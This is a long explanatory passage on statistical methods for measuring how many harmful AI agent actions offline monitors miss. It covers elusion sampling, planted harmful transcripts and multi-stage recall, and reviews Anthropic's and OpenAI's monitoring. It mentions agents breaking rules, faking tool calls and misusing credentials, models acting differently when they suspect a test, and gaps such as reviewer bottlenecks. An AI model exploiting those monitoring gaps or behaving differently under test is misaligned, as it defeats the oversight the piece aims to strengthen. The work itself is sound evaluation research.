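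The elusion rate is easier to quote than recall but is a poor substitute for it. A rate of 0.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 1.6% of all the transcripts were harmful. An audit that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 1.6% and a recall of zero.

Reviewers should also check what kinds of harm the monitor missed. In legal search, a missed document matters more if it concerns a topic that none of the found documents covered. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates the chance of missing such a topic at different levels of recall and collection sizes, and concludes that recall matters most. A monitor's misses may be more concentrated in particular kinds of harm than those estimates suggest. If both harmful transcripts in the sample contain a disabled approval rule, and none of the 120 confirmed ones does, the monitor may consistently miss that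 kind of harm even if its overall recall is high.

### When the sample contains no misses

If the 500 readings had turned up nothing harmful, the estimated recall would be 1.00, but some misses could still remain. With an elusion rate of e, the chance that 500 random transcripts are all harmless is (1 − e)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/500. In general, a sample of n with nothing in it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the limit is 0.6%, or about 59 misses, so recall could still be as low as 0.67. (The rule puts the whole 5% allowance on one side. With 2.5% on each side, as in the interval above, the lower limit would be 0.62.)

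Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *RealCompanion*. They built test items from long conversations between people and an AI companion, and had a model that took no part in building them check the labels of 1,530 items. The model flagged material questions about 443. The researchers read 119 of the unflagged items, found no defect in the labels, and reported that this "bounds the miss rate at roughly 2.5%", which is 3/119.

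That figure is an upper limit on the elusion rate, and the share of defects missed could be several times higher. An elusion rate of 2.5% among the 1,087 unflagged items would mean about 27 missed defects. The researchers confirmed defects in half to three quarters of the flagged items they read, depending on the type of item, so the model had found at least about 220. Its recall was therefore probably at least 0.89, meaning it missed at most 11% of the defects. This estimate assumes that the 119 items were a random sample of the unflagged ones.

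The check of 119 items supports a much higher recall than 500 clean readings would in the agent audit, because defects were common in the companion data and 27 misses would be few compared with the defects the model had found. Harmful transcripts are rare in the agent audit, so 59 possible misses would be about half as many as the 120 confirmed cases.

A team that wants to report high recall has a reason to read fewer unflagged transcripts, because a smaller sample is more likely to contain no harmful ones. If the true elusion rate is 0.4%, the chance of finding none is 13% with a sample of 500 and 67% with a sample of 100. A team that finds none and reports only the point estimate will report perfect recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of this "perverse incentive" in legal search and recommends reporting an interval, which gets wider as the sample gets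 smaller.

### Dividing the unflagged transcripts by score

Most monitors give every transcript a score, and a transcript just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one with a score near zero. Stratified sampling uses this information. The evaluator divides the unflagged transcripts into groups (strata), samples each one separately, and adds up the estimates:

misses = sum over strata of (transcripts in the stratum × harmful ones read / transcripts read)

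Suppose 800 of the unflagged transcripts scored near the threshold and 9,000 scored low. The reviewers again read 500, but this time they take 300 from the first group and 200 from the second.

| Stratum | Transcripts | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 800 | 300 | 9 | 24 | 45 |
| Low score | 9,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 135 |

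The estimate is 24 misses and a recall of 0.83. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the low-score group, where reviewers found no misses. If we assume that group has none, recall could be between 0.73 and 0.92, given the uncertainty about the near-threshold group. If we instead keep the near-threshold misses at 24 and assume 135 in the low-score group, the upper bound from the rule of three, recall falls to 0.43.

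Reading the other 500 near-threshold transcripts would give the exact number of misses in that group, but the upper bound of 135 misses among the low-score transcripts would stay the same. Reading 1,000 more low-score transcripts and finding no misses would lower that bound to about 23. Most reviewers would probably rather read the near-threshold transcripts, where they are more likely to find misses, but reading the low-score ones would improve the recall estimate much more.

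Dubois and colleagues recommend stratifying a scanner's validation set too, so that it covers near-threshold cases and every category the scanner uses. The evaluator then has to correct for the uneven sampling before calculating recall. Pooling the 200 flagged transcripts with the 500 others and counting directly gives a recall of 120/129, or 0.93, which is too high because the low-score transcripts are badly underrepresented.

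A general way to undo it is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If transcript i had a chance πᵢ of being read, it stands for 1/πᵢ transcripts:

misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful unflagged transcripts that reviewers read

A near-threshold transcript had a 300/800 chance of being sampled, so its weight was 2.67, and the nine harmful ones found give an estimate of 24 misses, as before. A low-score transcript had a 200/9,000 chance and a weight of 45. If reviewers had found one harmful transcript in that group, the estimate would have risen from 24 misses to 69, and recall would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.63.

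The weights also work for designs without neat strata, as long as every transcript had a known, non-zero chance of being read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tests whether four coding agents obey a file of rules, used a simple design of this kind. In the main set of runs, its author read every provisionally flagged step and a random fifth of the rest, so each violation found in that fifth counts five times and each flagged one counts once. If such a check found 40 violations in the flagged steps and 4 in the sampled fifth, recall would be 40/(40 + 20), or 0.67, whereas the raw counts would give 0.91.

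A stratified estimate is right on average even if the monitor's scores are poorly calibrated, because reviewers' readings, not the scores, determine the share of harmful transcripts in each stratum. Scores are well calibrated if they match the actual rates of harm, so that about 60% of the transcripts with a score of 0.6 are harmful. If they are poorly calibrated, the strata separate harmful from harmless transcripts less well, and the interval is wider. A simple random sample doesn't use the scores within the unflagged group, so calibration doesn't affect it.

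### Recall as a ratio

The intervals so far come from calculating recall at each end of an interval for the misses. This is reasonable when reviewers have read every flagged transcript, because the number found is then fixed. In a larger audit they may read only a sample of the flagged transcripts too, and both parts of the ratio become uncertain:

recall = found / (found + missed) = 1 / (1 + missed / found)

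Webber points out that an estimate of this ratio tends to be too high even if the estimates of "found" and "missed" are each right on average. In his example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 100,000 behind, 3,000 of them relevant. True recall is 0.25. If lawyers read 100 documents from each group, their estimates of recall average 0.31.

Elusion tests overestimate recall on average because underestimating the misses raises estimated recall more than overestimating them by the same amount lowers it. In the agent audit, underestimating the misses by 39 raises estimated recall from 0.75 to 1.00, but overestimating them by 39 lowers it only to 0.61. If the true recall is 0.75, tests with 500 readings will give an average estimate of 0.78, and tests with 100 readings will give an average of 0.84.

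The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, performs badly here. If the sample from the low-score stratum contains no harmful transcripts, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is calculated as if that stratum certainly had no misses. For the stratified example, this gives a recall of about 0.77 to 0.91, although much lower values are also consistent with the data.

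Webber tested nine kinds of interval by simulation, including in a scenario modelled on large legal searches. An interval that claims 95% confidence should contain the true recall 95% of the time. The textbook interval did so 86% of the time in the legal scenario. A cruder one, which treats all relevant documents as if the lawyers had sampled them at the same rate, managed 70%. The method he recommends reached 95%. For an audit, it works as follows:

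1. For each stratum, add half a harmful and half a harmless transcript to the counts from the sample.
2. Use these adjusted counts to draw a plausible number of harmful transcripts among those that nobody has read. (The draw comes from a beta-binomial distribution.)
3. Add the harmful transcripts that reviewers did read, and calculate recall.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times (Webber used 40,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

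This gives a recall interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.93 for the simple random sample with 2 harmful transcripts in 500, a little narrower than the exact interval. It gives roughly 0.47 to 0.88 for the stratified sample. Stratifying hardly helped because too few of the 500 readings went to the low-score group.

In the low-score stratum, the added half implies about 22 misses on average, nearly as many as the 24 that reviewers have evidence for. Adding one to each count instead of a half would imply about 44. When a large stratum contains no known harm, the estimate therefore depends substantially on the statistician's starting assumption, and an evaluator should say which one they used.

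Even a good method can't make up for too little data. In Webber's legal scenario, samples included an average of about 3,200 rejected documents, yet the 95% intervals still had an average width of 0.28.

### Choosing what to read

The evaluator in the stratified example divided the 500 readings badly. Importance sampling is a systematic way to choose which transcripts to read. It gives each transcript its own probability of selection, which is higher if the evaluator is likely to learn more from reading it, and then weights the results to correct for the unequal probabilities.

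Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out which selection chances give the least variable estimate for a fixed number of labels. For recall, the chance of selecting a transcript should be proportional to:

- R × √p if the monitor didn't flag it
- (1 − R) × √p if it did

Here R is the recall and p is the probability that the transcript is harmful. When recall is high, most of the reading should go to unflagged transcripts. Because of the square root, a transcript four times as likely to be harmful should have only twice the chance of selection, so large groups of unlikely transcripts still receive many of the readings. If the flagged transcripts have already been read, and 3% of the near-threshold transcripts and 0.1% of the low-score ones are harmful, the formula assigns about 335 of the 500 readings to the low-score group, compared with 200 in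 the example.

The estimate itself uses a weight w for each transcript read, equal to its chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance:

recall = (sum of w over harmful flagged transcripts) / (sum of w over all harmful transcripts)

But the evaluator doesn't know R or p. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents a program, OASIS, that estimates them as pairs are labeled. The task is to find records in two databases that refer to the same person or product, where non-matching pairs can outnumber matching ones by more than 3,000 to one. OASIS divides the pairs into strata by similarity score and uses the scores as a first guess at the share of matches in each stratum. It then picks a pair, asks a person to label it, updates its estimates for that stratum and for the overall score, and recalculates the selection chances before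 picking the next pair.

In its developers' tests, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) later extended the adaptive approach to other performance measures, for problems where only one item in a million is positive. A simpler refinement is Poisson sampling, which decides independently whether to include each item and so avoids selecting the same item twice, as ordinary importance sampling can. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports that Poisson sampling gave better estimates, both in theory and in experiments.

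Similarity scores for database records are probably a better guide to the truth than a monitor's scores are to its own misses. Badly calibrated scores are more dangerous in importance sampling than in a simple stratified sample. In the worst case, a group's estimated probability of harm is zero, so the formula never selects anything from it and any misses there stay hidden however many labels the evaluator collects. Marchant and Rubinstein prevent this by drawing a fixed fraction of the sample uniformly from the whole collection. The estimate is then guaranteed to approach the truth eventually, but an audit may run out of money long before that.

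Suppose the true number of misses is 39, with 24 near the threshold and 15 in the low-score group, and true recall is 0.75. The evaluator trusts the scores too much and reads 400 near-threshold transcripts but only 100 low-score ones, so each of those 100 has a weight of 90. About 85% of the time, the sample includes none of the 15 low-score misses, and estimated recall is around 0.83. When it does include any, it usually includes just one, and estimated recall is around 0.51. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but almost no single audit would produce an estimate close to 39.

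*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified and importance sampling to reduce this risk. It gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the collection, and uses importance sampling only within each stratum. Misleading scores can then distort which items are chosen within a stratum, but not how many labels the stratum gets.

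The table shows their results as efficiency relative to simple random sampling. A value of 6 means that random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be equally accurate.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
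| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On the proprietary data, where errors were about as rare as misses are in the agent audit, the combined method needed about 84% fewer labels than random sampling with a budget of 500. On the breast tumour data, the scores were a poor guide, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. The combination isn't always best, as the last row shows, and an adaptive version of importance sampling did even better on the handwritten digits.

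These savings apply to estimating a classifier's overall error rate, not its recall. In the agent audit, about 80 of the monitor's roughly 120 errors are false alarms, which reviewers have already found by reading the flags. Only the misses lower recall, and by definition they score below the threshold. Scores that predict errors well in general may be much worse at predicting misses, so an evaluator shouldn't count on reading 84% less.

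### Adding predictions for the unread transcripts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's predictions for the unread transcripts directly and corrects them with the human readings. The evaluator gets a predicted probability of harm fᵢ for every unflagged transcript, from the monitor or a second model. Reviewers read a random sample of n out of N and record yᵢ, which is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is:

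misses = (sum of fᵢ over all N) + (N/n) × (sum of yᵢ − fᵢ over the n read)

Suppose the model's predictions for all 9,800 transcripts add up to 60 misses. In the 500 that reviewers read, the predictions add up to 3.1, but only 2 transcripts are harmful. The correction is 19.6 × (2 − 3.1), or about −22, so the estimate is 38. If the predictions were far too low, adding up to 5 overall and 0.25 in the sample, the correction would be about +34 and the estimate 39. Bad calibration therefore doesn't bias the estimate, because the reviewers' readings correct for it in either direction.

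It can still make the result less precise. Suppose a second model catches half of the monitor's misses but also wrongly marks 2% of the harmless transcripts, and the evaluator uses its yes-or-no answers as the predictions. Harmless transcripts are so numerous that these mistakes make the variance of the estimate more than five times what it would be without the predictions. A later version of the method multiplies the predictions by a coefficient chosen to minimise the variance, so that poor predictions count for very little. With that version, the second model would reduce the reading needed by about 4%.

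That model is better used to choose which transcripts reviewers read. It would mark about 215 of the 9,800 transcripts, and reviewers who read all 215 would find about 20 of the 39 misses. They could then sample the remaining transcripts as a separate stratum, which would contain about half of the misses. Prediction-powered inference helps more when harm is common and the predictions closely match reviewers' decisions, which is unlikely among transcripts that a monitor did not flag.

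### Harmful actions that come in clusters

The methods above count transcripts. Estimating recall by action is harder because harmful actions tend to cluster. An agent that breaks a rule once may break it a dozen times in the same run. If the two harmful transcripts in the sample of 500 contain 1 and 12 harmful actions, the estimate is 19.6 × 13, or about 255 missed actions, and about 235 of them come from a single transcript.

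Treating the steps in a sample as independent makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. The design effect measures by how much. If each transcript contributes m steps, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is 0 if steps from the same transcript are no more alike than steps from different ones, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the number of independent steps that would be equally informative. For 100 transcripts of 240 steps each, with a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 13, so the 24,000 steps are worth only about 1,850.

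The rule of three fails in the same way. If reviewers find no harmful step in the 100 transcripts they read, up to 3% of transcripts could still contain harm. If a harmful transcript typically has five harmful steps, up to about 0.06% of steps could be harmful. This is five times the limit of 3/24,000, or 0.0125%, that the rule gives when applied directly to those 24,000 steps.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether AI code reviewers found planted defects in eight cases, with three runs on each case. Treating the 24 runs as independent gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 for two comparisons between reviewers. But a reviewer's three runs on one case usually all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated the case as the unit, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, and neither result was still significant. None of 178 claims was judged wrong, but because of the same clustering,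 Kwon declines to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the error rate. More runs on the same eight cases wouldn't have fixed the problem, and Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases.

An evaluator with a fixed number of reading hours should likewise spread them over many transcripts. Transcripts can also cluster, for instance when hundreds of agents work on the same task or copy each other's methods. An evaluator learns less from a random sample of 500 transcripts from ten such groups than from 500 unrelated runs, particularly if they want to apply the result to future tasks.

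### How many transcripts to read

The accuracy of the estimate depends much more on how many harmful transcripts the sample contains than on how many transcripts are read. With a simple random sample, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of harmful transcripts found. Finding two gives a standard error of about 70% of the estimate, and finding 16 gives 25%. At an elusion rate of 0.4%, reviewers would need to read about 4,000 transcripts to find 16 harmful ones.

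A team may only want to show that recall is at least some value R. If the audit has confirmed F harmful transcripts, it can have missed at most F(1 − R)/R of them. By the rule of three, a sample from the U unflagged transcripts that contains nothing harmful supports this claim with 95% confidence if its size is about

n = 3 × (U/F) × R/(1 − R)

The size of the collection matters only through the ratio U/F, the number of unflagged transcripts per confirmed harmful one. In the running example, this ratio is 9,800/120, or about 82.

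| Unflagged transcripts per confirmed harmful one | To show recall of at least 0.5 | At least 0.8 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 245 | 980 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 27,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 270,000 |

The figures are slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the collection. In the running example, about 2,000 readings would actually be enough for a recall of 0.9, provided the sample contains no harmful transcripts. At half an hour each, those readings would take 1,000 hours. Even if the audit's true recall were 0.95, about six misses would remain among the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, and a sample of 2,000 would have only about a 24% chance of avoiding them all. A good audit would usually fail this test, and the team would have to read more transcripts to make up for the misses it found.

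If reviewers wrongly label one harmless transcript in the sample of 500 as harmful, they add about 20 misses to the estimate, so a second reviewer should check every apparent miss.

If there are 10,000 unflagged transcripts for each confirmed harmful one, a team would have to read 30,000 of the unflagged ones to show that the audit found half of the harm. Few teams could read that many, so for harms this rare it is usually more practical to plant harmful actions in transcripts and count how many the audit finds.

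## What do planted harmful actions show about recall?

Long before anyone audited AI agents, software testers planted errors in programs to estimate how many real ones they missed. According to *Software Quality*, an article on measuring faults in programs, Harlan Mills of IBM described the technique in a 1972 report. One member of a test team puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others find as many faults as they can. Mills assumed that they would find the same share of the natural faults as of the planted ones.

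If an auditor plants S harmful actions, the audit finds s of them, and it also makes n correct findings of natural ones, the estimates are:

- recall = s / S
- natural harmful actions = n × S / s
- missed natural actions = n × (S − s) / s

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a university course page, gives a problem in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. That implies 300 natural faults, 81 of which remain. The 27 planted faults the testers missed are also still in the program, so someone has to remove them. An auditor likewise needs a private list of the planted transcripts, to remove them before reporting results.

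Suppose a team adds 50 planted harmful transcripts to the 10,000 in the running example, and the audit finds 40 of them. Estimated recall is 0.80, so the 120 natural findings imply about 150 natural harmful transcripts, of which the audit missed about 30. An exact 95% interval for recall runs from 0.66 to 0.90, which puts the misses between 13 and 61. Allowing for chance in how many natural cases the audit found makes this range a little wider. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, derived confidence limits for Mills's method, for a test of fixed size and for one that continues until the tester has enough evidence.

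Reading 500 random unflagged transcripts gave a range of 5 to 141 misses. Planting harmful actions gives a narrower range with much less reading, because reviewers open only the planted transcripts that the monitor flags. It also works just as well when natural harm is extremely rare. But the calculation depends on planted and natural actions being equally easy to find.

### When planted actions are easier to find

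If the audit's recall on natural harm is only 0.50, it missed 120 transcripts, four times as many as the estimate from planted transcripts. Planting more transcripts would narrow the interval around that recall estimate but wouldn't correct the error. With 5,000 planted and 4,000 found, the interval would be about one percentage point either side of 0.80.

Planting an action often leaves a seam, a place where the edited transcript is inconsistent. Suppose a tester takes a harmless 240-step coding session and inserts a command at step 90 that deletes a database table. If the agent reads from the same table without trouble at step 95, the monitor may flag the contradiction and be credited with noticing the deletion. Style can also reveal a planted action. A model that writes the harmful step may phrase it differently from the agent that wrote the rest, or invent tool results that are much tidier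 than real ones.

The tester can measure the effect of the editing itself by inserting harmless steps into other transcripts in the same way. Suppose the monitor flags 15% of these transcripts and almost none of the untouched ones. If the editing has the same effect on harmful transcripts, independently of their content, then a measured recall of 0.80 would drop to about 0.76 for the harmful content alone.

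A team can also test whether people can tell planted transcripts from natural ones. Reviewers get a shuffled set of 20 planted and 20 natural harmful transcripts and guess which is which. If they get 30 of the 40 right, the planted ones look different and need more work. If they get 22 right, the 95% interval for their accuracy still runs from 0.38 to 0.71, so a small check can expose bad planting but can't prove that the planting is good. The check can also only use natural examples that somebody found, and the natural actions that the audit missed, which the team wants to know about, could look quite different.

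Planted and natural actions may also differ in severity. Suppose half of the 50 planted actions are severe and half are minor, but most natural findings are minor:

| | Planted | Planted and found | Recall | Natural findings | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25 | 24 | 0.96 | 30 | 31 |
| Minor | 25 | 16 | 0.64 | 90 | 141 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 120 | 172 |

Estimating each group separately raises the estimated number of misses from 30 to 52 and lowers estimated recall from 0.80 to 0.70. Testers can match on transcript length in the same way, and some experiments plant actions in very long transcripts to measure the effect of length directly. But each extra division leaves fewer planted actions per group, so 50 planted actions won't support many divisions.

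Matching doesn't help with kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. When METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face, they added a search for faked tool calls only after finding some. A set of planted actions written the week before would probably have contained no faked tool calls, so recall on that set would not have shown that the search was missing.

Running an audit on transcripts of real incidents helps because the agents chose the harm themselves and nobody edited the transcripts. The most useful incidents are those discovered without the audit, for instance through a complaint from another company. If the audit were tested on incidents it had found itself, its measured recall would be close to 1. A monitor's developers may have tuned it on well-known incidents, and there are rarely enough lesser-known ones for a precise estimate.

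Planted actions can also be harder to find than natural ones. Testers who worry about deliberate sabotage tend to write subtle cases, while the natural cases may mostly be agents openly taking shortcuts. Recall on the planted cases would then underestimate recall on the natural ones, and the estimated number of misses would be too high.

### Two defects in one step

When testers plant a violation, the edit can break more rules than they intended, leaving their answer key incomplete. Xue (2026) found this mistake in his own answer key in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, which tested whether language models could find rule violations in the records of trading agents and of an agent that used software tools.

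Each trading record gives the share of the portfolio that the agent intended to put into an asset and the share that a risk check approved. In one case, no asset may exceed 0.35, and the record must show any change made by the risk check. Xue made three versions of the case:

- With no defect, the approved share is the one that the risk check really produced, with a record of any change.
- With one defect, the intended and approved shares are both 0.56, and nothing records that the limit was applied.
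- With two defects, the approved share is still 0.56 but the intended share is 0.28. The approval is over the limit and also differs from what the agent intended, without any record of a change.

In an earlier, similarly built set of tasks, the answer key for the two-defect version listed only the broken limit, so an auditor that correctly reported the unrecorded change was penalized for a false finding. The unrecorded change was a separate defect, but Xue had taken the low recall on these tasks as a sign that the auditors preferred a different reading of the same step. Correcting the key removed the wrong penalties, but auditors that hadn't reported the broken limit had still missed it.

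The old prompts also told the auditor that one record had been tampered with, or that exactly one step contained a single defect. This may have encouraged auditors to stop after one finding, though Xue couldn't separate that effect from other causes.

The new experiment used three versions of each of 100 cases, and the auditors were told that there might be no defect, one or several. A task was included only if two separately written rule checks produced the same full list of violations. The answer key is therefore complete for the four rules that apply to each kind of record, but a transcript could still contain a defect that neither check looks for.

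The table covers two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, and adds up the published counts for all three sources of cases. The "limit violation" is the approval over 0.35 or its equivalent in the tool-use records.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the limit violation when it was the only defect | 92 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Found it when there was a second defect | 81 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
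| Reported both defects | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Reported both defects and nothing else | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Reported something when there was no defect | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Precision over all 300 tasks | 0.149 | 0.199 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported defects in 98 of the 100 clean records, and its precision and hit counts imply roughly six findings per task. A test that counted only the planted limit violations would still make it look like an excellent auditor, because an auditor that reports that much will find many planted defects whether or not it has understood the record. Testers therefore need to run the audit on clean transcripts too and report both results.

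GLM-5 gave more exact answers over all 300 tasks, 108 against 29. More than half of those 108 came from clean records where it correctly reported nothing. On the two-defect tasks it got the exact answer only 7 times, because it usually missed one of the defects.

The second row matters most for the seeding estimate because testers often plant one harmful action per transcript, while natural harmful actions tend to come in clusters. GLM-5 found 78% of the limit violations when they were alone but only 37% when the same record had a second defect. Suppose it found 120 natural limit violations, each next to another defect. Dividing by the one-defect recall would give an estimated total of 154, while dividing by the two-defect recall would give 324. Xue tested only one combination of defects, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall fell much less, so the size of the drop may be different for other harms.

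He also repeated the earlier two-defect tasks, this time explicitly telling the auditors to check the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall for the limit violation rose from 0.30 to 0.83, and GLM-5's from 0.32 to 0.93. A tester who names the planted harms in the monitor's instructions will therefore measure high recall on a narrower audit than the real one. Testers should give the monitor the instructions it has in normal use.

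Any base transcript that contains unnoticed natural harm can have a similar problem. Besides rereading the apparent false findings, testers can run the audit on the unedited transcript, because a finding that appears in both versions didn't come from the edit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies use planted actions to test the monitors that watch their internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), covers Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies GovAI knew to have published anything on the subject. Offline monitors read a transcript after the agent has acted. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works as a whole.

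In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes how it audits Claude Code, the coding agent its employees use most. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 runs on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands for more than 90% of employees. Each time, it also reads the earlier actions in the transcript, so it covers more than 10% of all actions. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. A filter built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards common kinds of false alarm, and a tool built on the same model summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

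Anthropic tested the first monitor on four sets of planted transcripts. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals calculated from its figures.

| Planted transcripts | Number | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle attack scenarios, with tool results written by a model | 187 | 91% | 86% to 95% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Attacks supplied by trainee researchers | 46 | 98% | 88% to 100% |
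| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

The edited real transcripts are probably the most realistic, but there are only five, and detecting all five is compatible with a recall of about a half. The largest set gives the most precise estimate of recall, but a model made up its tool results. Anthropic calls the whole exercise an early pilot.

These recalls also can't be used to estimate how much natural misbehaviour the monitor missed. The planted transcripts contain attacks, while the natural misbehaviour Anthropic describes consists of things like using login credentials in ways the user didn't intend. The monitor might be better or worse at finding this kind of misbehaviour than at finding attacks.

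GovAI's main criticism is that the test stops too early. A planted transcript counted as found once the first monitor flagged it. Anthropic didn't test the filter, which could still discard the transcript as a false alarm. The summary could also leave out the harmful step. With 20 full readings for every 10,000 flags, a flagged transcript chosen at random has a 0.2% chance of a full reading. The later stages are supposed to do far better than chance, but the published recall figures don't show whether they do.

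OpenAI's main evidence was a comparison with employee reports. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 harmful transcripts, and employees report the 20 most blatant. A monitor that flags those 20 plus 30 of the other 80 has a recall of 1.00 against the employees' reports but a true recall of 0.50. The comparison would help identify a terrible monitor, which would miss even blatant cases, but it can't distinguish a fair monitor from an excellent one.

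OpenAI also planted some actions. Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of coding transcripts, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal tests. Each test alert is a planted action that the monitor found, but calculating recall would also require the number of test conversations that should have triggered an alert and didn't.

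GovAI makes five recommendations. Companies should report:

1. the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of use
2. the share of planted transcripts that reach a human reviewer
3. the share of those that the reviewer escalates
4. the time between an attack and its detection

The fifth is to make planted attacks resemble the real attacks the company is worried about, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

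Reports from later in 2026 answer some of these questions about coverage and timing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives separate monitoring rates for several kinds of internal traffic and says that human reviews almost always happen within a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of that month, reported that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. In one incident OpenAI described, its monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped after another two and a half hours.

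The second and third recommendations remain largely unanswered. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test monitors at both companies. In November 2026, they knew of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

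Anthropic's monitors now flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, compared with one in 500 in February. The wider coverage should catch more harmful transcripts at the first stage, but the later filters must now pick out the right 50 from ten times as many flags.

Readers can easily mistake a test of one stage for a test of the whole system. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on 7 April 2026 and three days later revised a passage about testing its monitoring system, to explain that the tests had covered only one key component.

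### Recall over all the stages

A harmful action has to get through every stage before the audit has found it. Recall for the whole audit is therefore a product:

recall = c × m × k × h

- c is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitoring covers
- m is the share of those that the monitor flags
- k is the share of the flagged ones that later filters keep and pass to a reviewer
- h is the share of those that the reviewer escalates

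With invented rates, 1,000 harmful transcripts might go through the audit like this:

| Stage | Rate | Harmful transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 |
| Covered | 0.80 | 800 |
| Flagged | 0.90 | 720 |
| Kept by filters | 0.70 | 504 |
| Escalated by reviewers | 0.90 | 454 |

The monitor has a recall of 0.90, but the audit's recall is only 0.45. If the company raised the monitor's recall to 0.99, the audit's recall would rise only to 0.50. Raising the filters' recall from 0.70 to 0.90 would bring the audit's recall to 0.58. A company that had tested everything except the filters would know only that the audit's recall was between 0 and 0.65.

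The number of transcripts that people can read limits k. If reviewers can open 50 transcripts a week and the monitor correctly flags 200 harmful ones in that time, k can't exceed 0.25, however good the filters are. Reviewer capacity is most likely to limit k during a large incident.

Each stage's rate must be measured on the harmful transcripts that reach that stage. Suppose half of the covered harmful transcripts are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 80% of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. The filters keep 95% of the flagged blatant ones but only 40% of the flagged subtle ones, so 63.5% of all the covered harmful transcripts reach a reviewer. A tester who tried the filters only on blatant examples would multiply 90% by 95% and get 85.5%.

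The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to plant the actions before the first stage and follow the same ones to the end. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies do this and report the miss rate, the share of planted flaws that neither the monitors nor the people catch. They cite two US precedents, airport security staff who see images of fake weapons on their live X-ray screens and clinical laboratories that must process samples whose results the inspectors already know. They warn that such tests probably overstate detection, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

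Tests of the whole audit also take up reviewers' time. At the rates in the table, about 25 of 50 planted transcripts would reach a reviewer, which is half a week's work for a team that reads 50 a week. Planting two a week would disturb the real work much less and make the test harder to recognise, but the test would take nearly six months, and the monitor might have changed several times by then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for outside evaluators. They could inspect how a company had handled past flags and whether anyone had reviewed them in time, but their findings may soon be out of date because the monitoring keeps changing. The work can also be expensive, as METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI model time.

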